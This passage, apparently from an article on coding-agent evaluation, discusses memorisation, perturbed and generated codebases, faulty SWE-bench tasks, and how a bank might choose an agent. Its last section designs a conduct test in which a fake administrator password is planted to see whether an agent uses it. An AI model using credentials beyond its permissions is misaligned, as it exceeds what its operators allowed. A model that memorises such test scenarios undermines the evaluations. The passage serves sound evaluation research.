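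Testing a commercial model on private code also means sending the code to the company that runs the model. Unless the contract forbids training on the code, the company's later models may have seen it.

### Code written by a model

A newly generated codebase has no published fix to recall, and its contents can match its supposed purpose from the start. For example, a model asked for a payroll system will write about salaries and tax codes. The team can also choose the language, size and subject.

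It is difficult to make a generated project large and untidy enough. Many people wrote SWE-bench's huge codebases over years, and left workarounds in them for problems that nobody remembers. A generated project will probably have fewer of these. Zhang and colleagues similarly say that synthetic tasks may not capture the complexity of human code and bugs.

Generated code may also be familiar and easy to follow for an agent built on a similar model, because language models tend to write common designs with predictable names. A high score would then be weak evidence of how well the agent handles unfamiliar code. If the same model writes the code and the tests, both can contain the same mistake about what the program is meant to do, so a person has to check them.

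These problems matter less when the generated part is small. A model can write tickets, configuration files and invented customer records for a real codebase, which is much easier than writing the whole project.

### How variants age

A perturbed variant stays useful only while models haven't trained on it. Once its maker publishes the altered code with its tests and fixes, a later model can memorise the new name `LedgerSuite` as easily as an earlier one memorised the original, `QuerySet`. A variant generated for a single run from an undisclosed seed doesn't exist before that run, so models can't memorise it word for word in advance.

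The seed has to be hard to guess. If a team publishes its program and uses seeds 1, 2 and 3, anyone can generate the same variants and train on them. A long random seed prevents this, and the team can release it after retiring the variants so that others can check the results.

A new seed may also change less than it seems to. Chen and colleagues prepare their name mappings and code rewrites in advance, and the seed selects among the mappings. If this material became public, a model could learn all of it.

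A generator that can produce many variants may still reuse a small vocabulary. Suppose a tool has four possible replacements for each of 500 words. It can produce 4<sup>500</sup> (about 10<sup>301</sup>) different mappings, so two runs will almost never get the same one. But if `Ledger` is one of the four replacements for `Query`, it will appear in about a quarter of the mappings. A model trained on a few dozen variants could learn that `Ledger` often stands for `Query`, and recognise the project in a variant generated from a new seed. Drawing replacements from thousands of words would make this harder.

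Training on many transformed copies could also defeat the method without any such dictionary. Developers of image classifiers routinely train on flipped and cropped copies of each picture so that the classifier learns to ignore those changes. A coding model trained on hundreds of perturbed copies of Django might likewise learn to ignore the names and recognise the code by what it does. The idea behind a repair is the same in every semantics-preserving variant, so the model would be trained on it hundreds of times.

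One result is consistent with this worry. When Chen and colleagues only reworded the issues, two of their three models did no worse. Those two models may not have been using memorized issue text, or their memory of it may have survived the paraphrasing. We can't tell which from this experiment.

Training on disguised copies might also teach a useful general skill, such as working in badly named code. To distinguish that skill from memory, researchers could train an open model on many variants of half the projects in a benchmark, then test it on new variants of all of them. An improvement on both halves would suggest general skill. If the model improved more on the projects it had trained on, it would be remembering them despite the disguise. A semantic mutation offers more protection against this because the remembered repair is wrong, but only if the training copies didn't include the same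 mutation.

### Faults that pass into every variant

Perturbation starts from existing tasks and keeps their faults. OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro in February 2026, when it stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores, but retracted that advice in July. By then, the best score on the public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months.

OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes the audit behind the retraction. An automatic filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks as possibly faulty. Investigating agents then ran tests and examined each repository, and a researcher who reviewed their findings judged 200 tasks broken. In a separate review, five engineers checked each flagged task and found 249 broken. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the public tasks were broken. Both reviews covered only the flagged tasks, so they would have missed any faulty tasks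 that the filter didn't flag.

Some of the broken tasks reject correct work because the tests check for details that the description omits or contradicts. In an example from Dan and colleagues, the instructions for a task on Vuls, a security scanner, were to keep application names exactly as the system returned them. Agents therefore reported `Sample.app`, but the hidden test required `Sample`. Renaming every class in Vuls would not have removed this contradiction. None of the agents tried on the original task solved it, but five out of five did after the researchers corrected the instructions.

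In other tasks, incomplete work can pass the tests. In a task from Flipt, a program for switching software features on and off, the tests check only how a new cache handles errors, so a cache that never stores anything passes.

*SWE-ABS* (2026) measures the effect of weak tests by adding stronger ones to SWE-bench Verified. The score of mini-SWE-agent with Gemini 3 Pro fell from 74.2% to 56.8%, a larger drop than any Chen and colleagues produced by disguising the code.

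Faulty tasks also shrink the measured difference between an original and its variant. If 30% of tasks fail whatever the agent does, a 10-point drop on the sound tasks is only a 7-point drop overall. Tasks that accept almost anything have the same effect.

Repairing a benchmark takes a lot of work. For the revised SWE-bench Pro, 23 engineers spent 404 hours on 200 flagged tasks, about two hours per task. When they changed a task's instructions, another engineer who hadn't seen the original task or its fix had to solve the task from the new text. Altogether, Dan and colleagues repaired 391 tasks and discarded 89. The total of 480 isn't comparable with OpenAI's 30%, because more than half of the repairs were to grading scripts or the test environment.

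The repaired set would be a good starting point for perturbation. At least one leading model has solved each of its 642 tasks, so none is impossible. Scores near the ceiling vary little by chance, so a fall from 97% to 92% would be easy to detect. Dan and colleagues list memorisation as a remaining limitation, since blocking the network stops an agent from looking up a fix but not from recalling it. Perturbation addresses that limitation, but the existing tools would need extending because many of the tasks are in Go, JavaScript or TypeScript.

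### Rewriting the request instead of the code

*Saving SWE-Bench* (2025) leaves the repository unchanged and rewrites the issues given to the agent. Its premise is that developers don't talk to a coding assistant the way they write a formal GitHub issue. The researchers studied usage data from a popular chat-based assistant and rewrote issues in the style of its users' requests. They did this for a public set of TypeScript tasks, a private set of C# tasks and SWE-bench Verified.

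They conclude that scores on the original issues overstate some models' abilities by more than 50% on the public benchmarks and by about 10% to 16% on the private one. If the 50% is relative to the score on the rewritten requests, an agent that resolved 60% of the original issues would resolve fewer than 40% of the rewritten ones.

Scores hardly fell when Chen and colleagues reworded issues without dropping any requirement, so most of the effect probably comes from users' requests containing less information than a full bug report. The larger effect on public tasks could mean that models remember the public issues' wording, but the private tasks are in another language and may differ in other ways. Rewriting the request therefore tests how well an agent handles the way people ask for help, while perturbing the code tests how well it handles an unfamiliar project.

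### Choosing for a team that measures bug-fixing skill

Suppose a bank wants to choose between agents A and B for its private Python services. It has 60 past bugs with good tests, which are the most relevant tasks it could use. But a score of 70% on 60 tasks is uncertain by about 12 points either way, so these tasks can't show which agent is better if the scores are close.

The bank could add 200 Python tasks from the repaired SWE-bench Pro, which includes Ansible, Open Library and qutebrowser. It runs both agents on the originals and on variants with consistent synonyms and a fresh seed, with the network blocked. The (invented) results might be:

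| Tasks | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| 200 public tasks, original | 97% | 94% |
| 200 public tasks, perturbed | 82% | 91% |
| 60 of the bank's own bugs | 63% | 70% |

Agent B is the better choice. Agent A scores higher on the originals, but B leads by 9 points on the variants, with an interval of about 7 points either way. B also does better on the bank's own bugs, though that result would be weak evidence alone.

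Before relying on the variants, the bank should make the same changes to its own code as a control. If A lost about 15 points there too, the new names would probably be the cause. The bank should then give the perturbed scores less weight, because its real code has sensible names.

### Choosing for a team that studies an agent's conduct

Suppose a team wants to know whether an agent will use an administrator's password that it finds while fixing a bug in a company's inventory software. The team needs one believable codebase, but not hundreds of tasks or a score it can compare with other teams' scores.

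Few companies would share their real code for such a test, even with credentials and customer records removed. A fully generated codebase avoids that problem, but it may look too tidy for one that a business has supposedly used for ten years.

A fork of a little-known open-source stock-keeping program is probably the best choice. Its code already deals with warehouses and orders, so it fits the story, and the agent is less likely to recognise it than it would be to recognise Django. The team needs to change only the project's name, its most distinctive terms and its history. The team should leave out decoys and odd control flow, which make the code less realistic and add nothing to this study. A model can write the surrounding tickets and staff notes, and the team can plant a fake password that works only inside the test environment.

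Before planting the password, the team should run the recognition test described earlier. If the agent recognises the project, switching to another obscure project may work better than altering this one further. The scenario will also become less useful once the team publishes it, because later models may be trained on text about the planted password. For those models, the team should change the story and the temptation as well as the names.
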